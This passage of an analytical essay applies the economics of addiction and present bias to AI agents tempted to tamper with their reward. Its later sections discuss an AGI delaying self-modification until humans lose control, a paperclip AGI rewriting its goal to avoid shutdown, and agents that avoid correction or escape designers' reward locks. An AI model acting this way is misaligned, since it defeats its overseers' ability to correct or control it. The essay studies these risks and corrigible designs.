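| Expected behaviour after this period | Later loss from tampering now | Weighted loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
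| Quits at once if habituated, then always works | 100 − 92 = 8 | 3.6 | Tampers |
| Works if fresh; if habituated, has a 38% chance of quitting each period | 100 − 88.9 = 11.1 | 5 | Works |
| Always tampers, whatever it does now | 77 − 70 = 7 | 3.15 | Tampers |

The top row is the naive forecast. A sophisticated agent can't believe it, because a habituated self that expected to quit next period would postpone quitting. The other two forecasts both come true if the agent believes them. If it expects to have trouble quitting, tampering looks worth 14 + 0.45 × 88.9 = 54 and work looks worth 55, so it never starts tampering. At the 38% figure, a habituated self finds quitting and continuing equally good, so it might do either. If the agent expects to tamper forever, tampering now looks worth 45.5 and waiting a period looks worth 44.65, so it tampers forever.

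An agent that could stay clean by resisting today has an extra incentive to resist, which O'Donoghue and Rabin call the incentive effect. Their pessimism effect works in the other direction, because an agent that expects to tamper tomorrow regardless has less to lose by tampering today. It would lose only 7 to habituation (from 14 to 7), while an agent that planned to work tomorrow would lose 8 (from 10 to 2).

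With a weaker bias, pessimism can make a sophisticated agent behave worse than a naive one. When β is 0.6, a fresh naive agent values steady work at 64 and tampering once at 63.7, so it works forever. It keeps working because it is wrong about how it would behave if it became habituated. A sophisticated agent that expects to tamper whatever happens values tampering at 51.8 and putting it off at 51.6, so it tampers forever.

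People disagree about which forecast a sophisticated agent would adopt. O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that life has a known final period, then choose the forecast that results as that period is moved further and further away. In the final period, the agent tampers in either state. In the period before that, it knows it will tamper next, so the weighted loss is 3.15, less than the gain of 4, and it tampers then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so addiction seems inevitable from the start.

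López (2004), in *Addiction and Self-Control*, objects that the players are all the same person and have no reason to settle on expectations that make every one of them worse off. In the example with β at 0.5, a fresh self expects 55 under the hopeful forecast and 45.5 under the gloomy one, while a habituated self expects 47 and 38.5. López also proposes a simpler rule for staying clean, which is not to start because starting means never stopping. The rule works in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model if an addiction never fades completely. It fails in the running example, where one period of work makes the agent fresh, because a habituated self that expected to stay clean afterwards would rather quit.

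López's objection is convincing when the agent has no known final period. If the agent knows its final period, backward reasoning implies that a sophisticated agent with β at 0.5 tampers from the first period, however long it has to run, whereas a perfectly patient agent without the bias waits until the last. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent that knows how its discounting will change always has at least one plan that none of its later selves would want to abandon, but it may have several, with different payoffs. They see this as another reason to build agents with time-consistent discounting.

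The gloomy outcome can be very harmful even when the bias is small. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare the possible loss with the lasting harm that one dose does to an unaddicted person who will keep using the drug. With β at 0.8 and γ at 0.95, a sophisticated person can lose up to 3.8 times that amount, while someone who must commit to his whole future course in advance can lose at most 0.23 times. If periods last a day and β is 0.99, the figures are 71 and 0.01. Their earlier paper *Doing It Now or Later*, which studies activities that a person does exactly once, similarly found that when rewards are immediate, a small present bias can severely harm only sophisticated people.

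O'Donoghue and Rabin nevertheless conclude that severe addictions are more plausibly due to naivety, because temptations tend to fade with age. In their example of a temporary temptation, a sophisticated person knows that the first dose would lead to a lifetime of use. He weighs the loss from that future at 9, which is more than the 8 he would gain now, so he abstains. He also knows that if he abstains now, he will resist the later temptation of 1, so addiction no longer seems inevitable.

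Sophistication doesn't help the agent that has a 0.6% chance of losing everything. That agent doesn't habituate, so resisting today doesn't weaken tomorrow's temptation. Tampering today looks worthwhile whatever it expects its later selves to do, so it will tamper unless it can restrict its later choices.

O'Donoghue and Rabin measure all these losses by the person's long-run preferences, because they regard present bias as an error. He and Zhou doubt that any uniform standard can rank naive and sophisticated behaviour. If a machine has a designated task, its designers can still measure how often it works on that task, and a naive agent may do better or worse than a sophisticated one by that measure.

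### Would a machine be time-inconsistent?

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that a rational agent can have present bias, even if it is an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Economists call an agent rational if it can compare any two options, ranks them consistently (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), and picks the one it ranks highest. An agent can meet these conditions without discounting the future at a constant rate. Paul Samuelson, who introduced the standard constant-rate formula in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary.

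Miller and Yampolskiy give the example of an agent that divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + t. On Monday it prefers a reward of 30 on Wednesday, which it values at 10, to a reward of 16 on Tuesday, which it values at 8. On Tuesday it prefers the 16, because the 30 is still a day away and worth only 15 to it. At each moment its preferences are complete and orderly, and it acts on them. It disagrees with its earlier self in the way two people can disagree without either being irrational.

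Miller and Yampolskiy see three ways in which an AGI might acquire its utility function. If the function emerges unpredictably from the program's code, they think it will almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. If the AGI takes on human preferences, it may also take on human inconsistency. And if programmers choose the function, they might choose an inconsistent one without realising it, so Miller and Yampolskiy urge them to pick a consistent one.

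Most possible discount functions are inconsistent, but that doesn't make a particular machine likely to have an inconsistent one, since neither designers nor training picks functions at random. Lattimore and Hutter say that constant discounting is the most common choice. Still, the discount factor a designer chooses for training needn't determine how the trained system weighs delays in its own plans.

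An inconsistency may also be too small to matter. With γ at 0.9, the naive agent in the running example starts tampering only if β is below 0.56, and puts off quitting only if β is below 0.69. A β of 0.9 would make it time-inconsistent without changing its behavior. Lattimore and Hutter's bound supports this in general, but it adds up the changes in the agent's weights over every step, so a machine that makes many decisions in quick succession could accumulate a large loss from small changes, much like O'Donoghue and Rabin's person with the slight daily bias.

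Miller and Yampolskiy mention that an agent able to borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money at that rate, and so consistently. This pressure towards consistency would apply to a machine that wants resources it can trade. It wouldn't obviously apply to a machine that wants its own reward signal, because the machine can't lend this period's signal and collect it later with interest.

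They also concede that an AGI might rewrite its own discounting so that its later selves would follow its current plans, though it might be unable to do so or have reasons not to. Their argument therefore shows that a rational machine could be time-inconsistent, but it gives little basis for estimating how likely this is or how long the inconsistency would last.

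## Do addicts look ahead? Evidence from prices

People who planned their addiction may smoke as much as people who didn't, so economists test whether smokers look ahead by studying how they react to news about prices. A smoker who plans should smoke less this year if he expects the price to rise next year, because he will smoke less after the rise and a strong habit will then be worth less to him. A smoker who ignores the future won't react until the price changes.

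The running example works the same way. Suppose the operators announce that, from the next period on, each period of tampering will reduce the agent's reward by 1. Without this penalty, a fresh agent with γ at 0.55 tampers forever. With it, if the agent tampers today, its best plan is to quit in the next period. That plan is worth 21.8, less than the 22.2 from steady work, so the agent works today even though the penalty hasn't started. An agent with γ at 0 considers only today's reward, which is 14 for tampering and 10 for working, so it tampers.

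The test can miss planners. A habituated agent with γ = 0.55 will quit only when the fee arrives, because quitting at once is worth 14.2, while tampering for one more free period and then quitting is worth 14.8. Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), point out that people for whom quitting is all or nothing may as well wait for the price to change. The test works better if smokers can cut down gradually, so that smoking less now makes it easier to smoke less later.

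### Cigarette sales and next year's price

Becker and Murphy worked with the economist Michael Grossman to test their theory in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (1990). They used annual cigarette sales per head in the American states from 1955 to 1985, a total of 1,516 observations. State taxes made up about a fifth of the average price and varied widely, so smokers in different states faced different prices.

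Their equation relates this year's sales to last year's sales, next year's sales, this year's price, income and other influences. If smoking is addictive, higher sales last year should go with higher sales now. If smokers also plan, higher sales next year should also go with higher sales now, and this effect should be γ times that of last year's sales. If smokers ignore the future, next year's sales should have no effect.

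Sales in neighbouring years could also move together for other reasons, such as a long recession that puts people under stress. Becker and colleagues therefore predicted past and future sales from past and future prices, and used these predictions in the equation instead of the actual sales. They also allowed for smuggling from low-tax states and for nationwide changes from year to year, such as news about the dangers of smoking.

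| A 10% price rise that | Reduces smoking by |
|---|---|
| is permanent | 4% in the short run, 7.5% in the long run |
| lasts one year | 3% in that year |
| lasts one year | 1.5% in the year after |
| lasts one year | about 0.7% in the year before |

The last row is the evidence of foresight. Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), the published version, also reports that the long-run response is almost twice the short-run one, as one would expect of a habit that takes time to weaken.

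The estimates are much less informative about patience. The effect of next year's sales was only 0.31 to 0.64 times that of last year's, which would mean that smokers care about next year roughly a third to two-thirds as much as this year. Becker and colleagues call this implausibly low, and suggest that smokers can't foresee prices well enough to react to them fully. When they let the habit fade gradually and fixed γ in advance, values from 0.7 to 0.95 gave similar results. In that version, future prices had essentially no effect on current smoking, although future consumption still did. So even if these smokers looked ahead, the data can't establish how much weight they gave the future, and whether the agent in the running example tampers depends on that weight.

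### Taxes enacted but not yet in force

Gruber and Köszegi doubted that the sales data showed any foresight. Legislatures enacted only 8 of 160 state tax changes between 1973 and 1996 a year or more before they took effect, so most smokers could hardly have known next year's price. The data also record sales to retailers rather than smoking, so people who stocked up before a price rise would appear to be smoking more.

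Slow trends are a more serious problem. Suppose taxes rise fastest in the states where smoking is falling fastest. Low smoking this year will then go with high prices next year, even if no smoker thinks ahead. In an earlier version of the paper, Gruber and Köszegi (2000) called the previous results "very fragile". When they used taxes instead of prices, the effect of next year's tax had the wrong sign over the original period. When they allowed each state its own trend, higher taxes next year went with more smoking this year.

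Gruber and Köszegi's own test uses the gap between when a cigarette tax is passed and when it takes effect, when smokers can know about the tax but don't yet have to pay it. In 68 cases the gap included at least one full month, and the longest gap was seven months. To measure smoking, they used birth records, which from 1989 stated whether the mother smoked and how much. With about 4 million births a year, they could estimate average smoking among new mothers for each state and month. They then compared these averages with both the tax in force and the tax already enacted, allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from month to month.

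A tax large enough to raise the price by 10% reduced smoking by about 1.8% before it came into force, with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points either way. This early drop was roughly half of the eventual fall. Gruber and Köszegi got similar estimates, of 1.5% to 1.7%, when they allowed for separate state trends or looked only at changes around each announcement.

Sales moved in the opposite direction after California announced in November 1988 that its cigarette tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January. They rose from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell to around 6. Stocking up also takes foresight, but only about prices, and people would do the same with a non-addictive product such as tinned soup.

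Shops could have caused the early fall in smoking by raising prices ahead of the tax, but the available price data suggest they didn't. After Alaska enacted a 70-cent tax to start in October 1997, the price rose by 4 cents in the third quarter and 88 cents in the fourth. Publicity around a new tax might also have made mothers less willing to admit to smoking. Gruber and Köszegi found an effect from the size of the tax but none from the announcement itself, though they concede that larger taxes may attract more publicity.

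This is better evidence of foresight than the annual sales figures, but it comes from women about to give birth, who have unusually strong reasons to think about the future and to look for an occasion to quit. The test also covers only a few months, while the main harm from smoking comes decades later.

### Why looking ahead doesn't prove consistency

Rational addiction theory also assumes that people keep to their plans. Gruber and Köszegi dropped this assumption by adding present bias to Becker and Murphy's model. Smokers in the new model still cut down when they expect a price rise, provided smoking is addictive enough. They expect to smoke less later, which makes a cigarette less valuable to them now.

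The same fee that stopped the time-consistent agent can also stop a present-biased one. Without the fee, the sophisticated agent with γ at 0.9 and β at 0.6 tampers forever because it expects to tamper later whatever it does today. If a fee of 1 is announced to start next period, its later selves will work if they are fresh and quit tampering if they are habituated. Tampering today is then worth 63.7 and working 64, so the agent works from today on. The response to the announcement alone wouldn't distinguish this agent from the one with γ at 0.55 and no bias.

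In principle, present-biased smokers should respond differently to future price changes depending on how far off the changes are. Gruber and Köszegi worked out a test of this but couldn't run it, because their estimate was too imprecise even when they grouped together all the months before a tax took effect.

Gruber and Köszegi rely instead on indirect evidence. The average American smoker tried to quit about once every eight and a half months, and 54% of serious attempts failed within a week. Among high-school seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 72% of those who expected to be smoking in five years were smoking then, as were 74% of those who expected not to be. A time-consistent smoker might keep trying to quit because he doesn't know how hard it will be, but Gruber and Köszegi think it implausible that people learn so slowly. The seniors' mistake could also come from projection bias.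 Another possible test is whether smokers want ways to restrict their own later choices, since a time-consistent planner would have no use for them.

### Two models, two taxes

The two models can predict the same behaviour but imply different answers about whether a tax helps the smoker. In the running example, neither agent ever pays the fee, because both stop tampering as soon as they hear of it. The fee still lowers the time-consistent agent's prospects from 22.6 to 22.2, but it raises the present-biased agent's from 77 to 100 by its long-run measure and from 51.8 to 64 by its present-biased one.

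If smokers are time-consistent, the best tax covers only the harm they do to other people. Gruber and Köszegi cite an estimate of 33 cents a pack, which leaves out second-hand smoke and the long-run costs of low birth weight. If smokers are present-biased, the tax should also reflect the harm they do to their future selves. Gruber and Köszegi value a year of life at about $99,000, using standard estimates of what people will pay to avoid a risk of death. Smokers die 6.1 years early on average, so each pack costs the smoker about $30 in lost life.

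A present-biased smoker gives this harm too little weight. With a monthly β of 0.9, she ignores a tenth of it, or about $3 a pack. If she is sophisticated, the best tax is lower than that, because she already smokes less to restrain her later selves. It ranges from $0.33 to $2.89, depending on how quickly the habit fades and how strongly past smoking drives present smoking. Smoking settled at a new level fairly quickly after tax changes, which rules out the combination with the lowest tax. Gruber and Köszegi conclude that the tax should be at least a dollar higher than in the rational addiction model. The average tax at the time was 65 cents. They would set a still higher tax for naive smokers, because it must also correct false beliefs about quitting.

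The extra dollar depends on the value of β, which Gruber and Köszegi assumed to be modest and did not estimate from their data. If β is 1, the extra tax is zero. The response to announced taxes is consistent with both values of β, so we can't use it to tell which tax is right.

### The milk problem

Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the standard sales equation to goods that nobody considers addictive. In Canadian data, milk, eggs and oranges all appeared rationally addictive, and milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes.

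The main reason is that consumption of most goods changes slowly. Suppose that nobody plans ahead, and each year's departure from average consumption is 90% of the previous year's plus some random variation. The best estimate of one year's consumption from the years before and after still gives each a weight of about 0.5, because the middle year tends to lie between them. Someone who mistook this pattern for planning would conclude that consumers care about next year as much as about this one. Researchers try to prevent this mistake by using prices to predict sales in the neighbouring years. But in simulations, Auld and Grootendorst found that false signs of addiction were still likely, for example when consumption was very persistent or when even a little of the variation in prices was a response to demand. They concluded that such data will often be insufficient to tell rational addiction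 from mere persistence.

In *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, Dragone and Raggi (2021) argue that the problem lies in the standard equation, not the theory. Many consumption paths satisfy that equation, but on all except one, consumption eventually explodes. They reanalysed the same Canadian data using an equation for the one stable path, which leaves out next year's consumption and lets them test directly whether next year's price matters.

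| Good | Effect of last year's consumption | Effect of next year's price (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.88 | −0.140 (0.015) |
| Milk | 0.77 | 0.285 (0.169) |
| Eggs | 0.83 | 0.021 (0.050) |
| Oranges | 0.75 | 0.136 (0.120) |

Only cigarettes pass, because for the other goods the effect of next year's price is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But Dragone and Raggi count a response in either direction as looking ahead, because people may stock up before a price rise. The estimate for milk is 1.7 times its standard error, so with a slightly more precise estimate of the same size, milk would again have counted as rationally addictive. The cigarette result also comes from a single national series, and Gruber and Köszegi's objection applies to it: taxes may rise while smoking is falling for other reasons.

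### Tests of consistency and self-control

In *Rational Addiction and Time Consistency*, Piccoli and Tiezzi (2020) tried to distinguish time-consistent smokers from naive present-biased ones. The standard equation contains too little information to do this, so they used a version that also includes last year's and next year's prices. Using data that followed individual Russians over time, they could not reject the hypothesis that smokers are time-consistent.

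This is weak support for consistency. Prices in neighbouring years tend to move together, which makes their separate effects hard to measure, and a test with little power seldom rejects any hypothesis. Piccoli and Tiezzi could estimate only an upper limit for β. A lower β means a stronger bias, so their estimate can't rule out a strong one. Their method also doesn't apply to sophisticated smokers.

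Experiments avoid some of these problems. In *Do Addicts Behave Rationally?*, Fehr and Zych (1998) induced addictive preferences in their participants and therefore knew the best plan. The participants consumed systematically more than that plan called for. Field experiments with random assignment rule out slow trends as an explanation, because the people who hear about a future change are chosen at random. The handwashing and smartphone experiments used random assignment, but their results on foresight were mixed.

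Allcott and colleagues estimated from their smartphone experiment that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. If people were time-consistent and forecast their tastes correctly, the share would be zero. In a 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues still put the effect of digital addiction at about a third of use. The estimate depends on the economists' model, and social media may not be a good guide to nicotine. Still, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the full theory of rational addiction.

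### Could the theory fail a test?

Rogeberg argues in *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* that the theory is unfalsifiable because it is so flexible. Economists have built models in which rational plans lead to consumption that rises, falls, cycles, stays level or varies chaotically, and to both sudden and gradual quitting. If one set of preferences doesn't fit, a theorist can assume another and support it with a plausible story. Rogeberg calls the results mock explanations, because they reproduce a pattern without identifying what causes it.

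The price test partly answers him. If smokers had ignored announced taxes, that would have counted against Becker and Murphy's model, at least for a habit that people can reduce gradually. But researchers have often used the test in ways that make it hard for the model to fail. They count a fall in consumption before a price rise as planning, and they can count an increase as planning too. Becker and colleagues attributed an implausible discount factor to uncertainty about prices. Passing the test also doesn't rule out present bias, because present-biased smokers would pass it too.

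Rogeberg also distinguishes predicting behaviour from judging welfare. A model that treats smokers as planners might forecast cigarette sales well even if smokers don't plan. It could not then show that smoking makes them better off, because that conclusion depends on smokers actually solving the problem the model describes. The dispute over the cigarette tax is an example.

Many economists working on the theory seem to share some of these doubts. Melberg and Rogeberg (2010), in *Rational addiction theory*, surveyed researchers who had published on it. A majority considered the literature a success story for economic reasoning, but a majority also considered the evidence weak. While 73% said that the theories enrich consumer theory and 56% that they offer insights into welfare and public policy, only 44% thought them useful for predicting total consumption, and 27% saw them as evidence that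 addictions are a sequence of rational, welfare-maximising choices.

### What carries over to a machine

The price studies suggest that addiction and foresight can coexist. At least some smokers seem to adjust to a price before they have to pay it, yet they still smoke. Similarly, if a machine responded in advance to an announced penalty for tampering with its reward, that would be a sign of planning, but it wouldn't assure us that the machine would leave its reward alone once the penalty was lifted.

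The studies have no bearing on how a machine would value a future in which its reward has changed, because the price tests don't measure the standard by which smokers judge next year's cigarettes. The fresh agent, for example, scores every period at today's rates, 14 for tampering and 10 for work. If the operators announced a fee of 5 on tampering from the next period on, it would tamper today and work afterwards. An economist who saw no response before the fee began might conclude that the agent can't look ahead, although it had predicted the fee correctly and planned around it.

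## Commitment devices

Consistent and present-biased smokers can react to a future tax in the same way, but they should differ in whether they will pay to restrict themselves. A commitment device lets an agent restrict or penalise its own later choices. A time-consistent planner would pay nothing for one, because its later selves will carry out its plan anyway. A naive present-biased agent wrongly expects the same of its later selves, so it sees no need for a device. A sophisticated one expects its later selves to abandon the plan, so it has a reason to pay. He and Zhou point out that, besides the naive "spendthrift" and the sophisticated "thrift", Strotz described a "precommitter", who works out the best plan once and then sticks to it. A thrift can become a precommitter if it finds a device that works.

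### What a restriction is worth

Suppose the agent in the running example is habituated, with γ at 0.9 and β at 0.5. It would most like to tamper once more and quit in the next period, a plan it values at 48.4. But if it is sophisticated, it knows that it will want to postpone quitting again when that period comes. It values quitting now at 47, so a device that made it quit next period would be worth up to 1.4 to it.

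The figure of 47 assumes that the agent expects not to tamper again after quitting. An agent that expects to tamper forever, whatever it does now, gains more from a lock. The table shows how much each type of agent would give up for a lock that forces the agent to work in every period from the next one on.

| Habituated agent, γ = 0.9 | Expects without the lock | Expects with it | Would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
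| Time-consistent (β = 1) | 92 | 92 | Nothing |
| Naive (β = 0.5) | 48.4 | 48.4 | Nothing |
| Sophisticated, expects to stay clean | 47 | 48.4 | 1.4 |
| Sophisticated, expects to tamper forever | 38.5 | 48.4 | 9.9 |

The naive agent would also gain 9.9, because it will in fact tamper forever, but it can't see this.

A lock can also encourage a first dose. A fresh sophisticated agent that expects to have trouble quitting works forever, which is worth 55. With a free lock, it can tamper today and commit to quitting tomorrow, which is worth 55.4, so it tampers once. By its long-run measure, tampering once is worth 96.8, while working forever is worth 100.

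Paying to escape an addiction isn't always a form of commitment. Becker and Murphy's consumer may pay to reduce his habit stock, but he would be worse off if someone only blocked his access to the drug. Paying for a treatment that removes cravings is therefore consistent with rational addiction. To test the theory, we have to offer people something that restricts their choices without reducing their cravings.

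### Paying to avoid temptation

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, an agent has another reason to want restrictions, because resisting temptation is unpleasant. Each option has a commitment value, which is what it would be worth if it were the only option, and a temptation value, which for an addictive drug grows with past use. The agent picks the option with the highest sum of the two. Its utility is that sum minus the temptation value of the most tempting option available.

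Suppose working has a commitment value of 10 and no temptation value, while tampering has a commitment value of 5 and a temptation value of 3. The totals are 10 and 8, so the agent works, but resisting the temptation reduces its utility to 10 − 3 = 7. It would accept a loss of up to 3 to have tampering removed as an option, even though it never tampers. A present-biased agent would accept no loss for this, because it values a restriction only if the restriction changes what it does.

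Now suppose past tampering has raised the temptation value to 6. The totals are 10 for working and 11 for tampering, so the agent tampers, and its utility is 11 − 6 = 5. A penalty of 2 would lower the total for tampering to 9 and make the agent work again. But the temptation would remain, so the agent's utility would be 10 − 6 = 4, which is lower than when it tampered. This is why taxes harm addicts in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, while bans can help them.

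Gul and Pesendorfer therefore expect smokers to oppose cigarette taxes, whereas Gruber and Köszegi's sophisticated smokers should vote for them. Gul and Pesendorfer cite a 2002 Connecticut poll in which 66% of smokers opposed a 61-cent tax increase and 32% supported it, compared with 78% support among non-smokers. The poll does little to show which theory is right, because naive smokers would oppose the tax too, and some smokers may have supported it to reduce the state's deficit.

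Leicester and Levell (2016), in *Anti-Smoking Policies and Smoker Well-Being*, found evidence that favours present bias. They used a survey that followed British people from 1991 to 2008 to compare likely smokers with people less likely to smoke. When tobacco taxes rose, the reported well-being of likely smokers improved modestly relative to the others. Bans on smoking in public places had no such effect, but several studies suggest that these bans did little to reduce overall smoking. Gul and Pesendorfer had objected to an earlier study of this kind, arguing that people may be happier after a painful operation even if it was not worth having.

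In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002), Gul and Pesendorfer describe their model as time-consistent. So if people pay for restrictions, that is evidence against Becker and Murphy's theory, but it doesn't prove that people's preferences are time-inconsistent.

### Two field experiments

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a commitment contract with 2,000 smokers in the Philippines. A bank offered 781 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that paid no interest. Smokers who accepted deposited at least 50 pesos (about $1) and could add more but not withdraw for six months, when they took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got their money back. If they failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave it to charity.

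Only 83 of the 781 (11%) signed up. They eventually put an average of about 550 pesos at risk, roughly a fifth of a month's income. People who said they tried to avoid situations that made them want to smoke were more likely to sign up, as one would expect of sophisticated smokers. This link was weaker once the researchers controlled for other differences.

The contract seems to have helped some of them. In a surprise test a year after the offer, smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, whose pass rate was between about 9% and 15%. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people who weren't tested. The estimates are only marginally statistically significant, but they compare everyone who was offered the contract with the control group, so they don't just reflect the motivation of those who signed up.

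*Alcohol and Self-Control* (Schilbach, 2019) found much stronger demand among 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India. For three weeks the men visited an office each evening and took a breathalyser test. One group chose how the study would pay them for the following week. They could take 60 rupees for a visit after drinking and 120 for a sober one, or a fixed payment whatever the test showed. Schilbach offered fixed payments of 90, 120 and 150 rupees.

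A man who expected to be sober most evenings might choose the sobriety incentive over a fixed 90 rupees just to earn more. The incentive paid at most 120 rupees, so a man who chose it over a fixed 120 could lose money but not gain any, yet about half the men chose it. About a third still chose it over a fixed 150, which meant giving up 30 rupees, about a tenth of their daily earnings, even on a sober day. A time-consistent planner who wanted to be sober could have taken the 150 and stayed sober anyway.

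Some men may have chosen the incentive to please the researchers. Schilbach can't rule this out, but notes that the stakes were considerable. He also notes that demand rose slightly over three rounds of choices, although men who had misunderstood the offer should have learned to avoid it.

The incentives raised the share of men who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, or about a third. But the men's total drinking hardly changed, because the incentives covered only what the breathalyser could detect at the office, and most of those who responded drank later in the day. Still, the men offered incentives saved over 50% more money at the office than the control group, so daytime sobriety may have been valuable even without much change in total drinking.

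### Why few people commit and many commitments fail

Demand is rarely as high as it was in Chennai. Schilbach cites an experiment in which 59% of American students accepted a free restriction on their later choices, but only 9% would pay 25 cents for it. He suggests that the drivers were less naive than most people because they had been drinking for over a decade on average. They had also tried the incentives before choosing, and they were giving up part of a study payment rather than money they had already earned.

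Besides naivety, people may avoid commitment because of its disadvantages. In *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?* (2015), Laibson calculates that these often outweigh the perceived benefits. One disadvantage is the loss of flexibility. In the running example, the lock is worth 1.4 to the hopeful agent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that quitting next period will reduce utility by an extra 40, perhaps because of an emergency. Discounted to today, the expected loss is 0.45 × 0.1 × 40 = 1.8, so the agent would rather quit now than use the lock.

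People may also restrain themselves without any device. In *Addiction and Bright-line Rules*, Dong (2025) models a sophisticated present-biased consumer who follows a rule under which a small lapse leads to a full relapse. The threat of relapse gives each self a reason not to lapse. In this model, a consumer with a low habit stock can avoid excessive use only by adopting such a rule, while a consumer with a high enough stock can't avoid it at all. So people who don't demand commitment contracts aren't necessarily time-consistent or naive.

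Of the 83 Filipino smokers who signed, 54 failed the six-month test. They lost an average of about 277 pesos, while those who passed had about 1,080 at stake. Giné and colleagues suggest that smokers may have been overconfident, partly naive or subject to projection bias. Others may have known the odds and thought a serious attempt to quit was worth the money. The smaller deposits limited the losses but may have been too small to change behaviour. The experiment can't test this, because smokers chose how much to deposit.

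Partial naivety can explain why someone would choose too small a penalty. Suppose the habituated agent has a β of 0.5 but expects its next self to have a β of 0.65. It predicts that its next self will value quitting immediately at 60.5 and tampering once more before quitting at 60.8, so a penalty of 0.5 on tampering looks sufficient. But in the next period β is still 0.5, so the agent values the two options at 47 and 48.4, and only a penalty above 1.4 would work. The agent tampers and incurs the penalty, whereas a fully naive agent would have tampered without one.

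Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, argues that even naive people may choose organisations whose members have done well in the past. If those organisations do well partly because they restrict their members, naive people will benefit from commitment without knowing they need it.

### Agents that can rewrite their own discounting

Miller and Yampolskiy propose a repair for machines with time-inconsistent preferences. Their example agent divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + t. Given a choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, it plans on Monday to wait for the 30, but on Tuesday it takes the 16. To prevent this, it can rewrite its utility function on Monday to divide by 1 + t + m, where m is the number of days since the rewrite.

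| When and how the agent judges | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16/2 = 8 | 30/3 = 10 |
| Tuesday, without the repair | 16/1 = 16 | 30/2 = 15 |
| Tuesday, after the repair | 16/2 = 8 | 30/3 = 10 |

The repair permanently fixes each date's weight at its Monday value, so the agent still prefers the 30 on Tuesday and waits for it. The same method works for any discount function. It is also more reliable than a lock, because a later self that could rewrite the program might remove a lock it disliked but would have no wish to undo the repair.

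A repaired agent is time-consistent, so it carries out its plan, but the plan may be to tamper. If the fresh agent with γ at 0.9 and β at 0.5 repairs itself today, it tampers once and then works forever, just as it would with a free lock. The repair can even cause tampering that wouldn't otherwise happen. Without the repair, an agent that counts only this period and the next always plans to tamper next period and never does. If it repairs its weights today, it works now and tampers next period, for a total of 24 instead of the 20 it would get by working twice.

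Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an AGI might not make the repair. Its creators may have prevented it from changing its utility function, or it may dislike such changes. It may wait until humans no longer control it, to avoid revealing that it can modify itself. It may be in such a hurry to acquire resources that even a few nanoseconds' delay is too long. If it travels near the speed of light or close to a black hole, it may be unable to reliably measure how much time has passed since the rewrite.

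Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that the agent could also control its later self by making that self less intelligent or corrupting its information, so that it would trust the earlier plan over its own judgement. This form of commitment would be dangerous because the weakened agent might make worse decisions about everything else.

Their list leaves out naivety, which may be the most common reason people don't commit. A machine that wrongly predicts it will keep to its plans has no reason to repair itself, even if the repair would be easy.

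### Locking the reward function

An agent can also commit itself by preserving its reward function. This ensures that its later selves will pursue what it values now, even if their values would otherwise have changed.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a case in which an agent commits itself by changing its goal. An AGI that wants only to make paperclips fears that its programmers will switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and makes its code easier to read so that they can check. This serves its original goal, because it will make more paperclips than if they had switched it off. The programmers would still need to know that it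 hadn't hidden a mechanism to restore the old goal later.

Preserving a reward function protects it from correction as well as tampering. Suppose a time-consistent agent with γ at 0.9 scores 10 for each period of work and 0 for tampering. There is a 10% chance that a fault will change its reward function next period and make it tamper forever. The change would lose it work worth 90 by its present function, so it would give up as much as 9 in reward to prevent it. Now suppose there is no fault, but a 10% chance that its designers will give it a different task, for which its present function gives no credit. The loss would again be 90, so the agent would give up just as much to prevent the change. Its choice depends on how much it would lose by its present function, whether or not the change is an improvement.

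This is why an agent in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld walks around the user when it foresees the user's correction. Designers who want an agent to protect its reward function from accidents therefore have reason to keep control of the mechanism that locks it.

If the designers set the lock, they can prevent the agent from editing its reward function and still edit it themselves. Their lock also works on a naive agent, which wouldn't set one itself. In the Chennai experiment, which is a loose comparison, the men who could choose their payment scheme arrived sober about as often as the men who had to accept the incentive. But only about two-thirds of the first group chose the incentive, so it may have had a larger effect on the men who wanted it, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

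An agent may also want to escape a lock it didn't choose. The sophisticated habituated agent would welcome being made to quit next period, but the time-consistent one with γ at 0.6 would gain 0.5 by escaping. With γ at 0.9, an agent that could edit its reward function to get 14 from tampering in every period would gain 40 by escaping (140 instead of 100). The agents with the most to gain by tampering therefore resist designers' locks the most. These locks also cover only the routes to tampering that the designers thought of, much as the breathalyser missed drinking later in the evening.

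Everitt and colleagues describe a design that aims to make the agent follow corrections without giving it a reason to influence them. The agent maximises the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed a fixed, safe course of action. In the gridworld, the safe course is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the safe course would have led to a function that rewards diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Avoiding the user gains it nothing, because its actual route doesn't change what it would have learned on the safe one. The design depends on the agent predicting the user's corrections accurately, and it can require a lot of computation. The agent may also have an incentive to find out more about what the correction would have been, and could try to do so in ways its designers wouldn't want.

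## When learned habits override the plan

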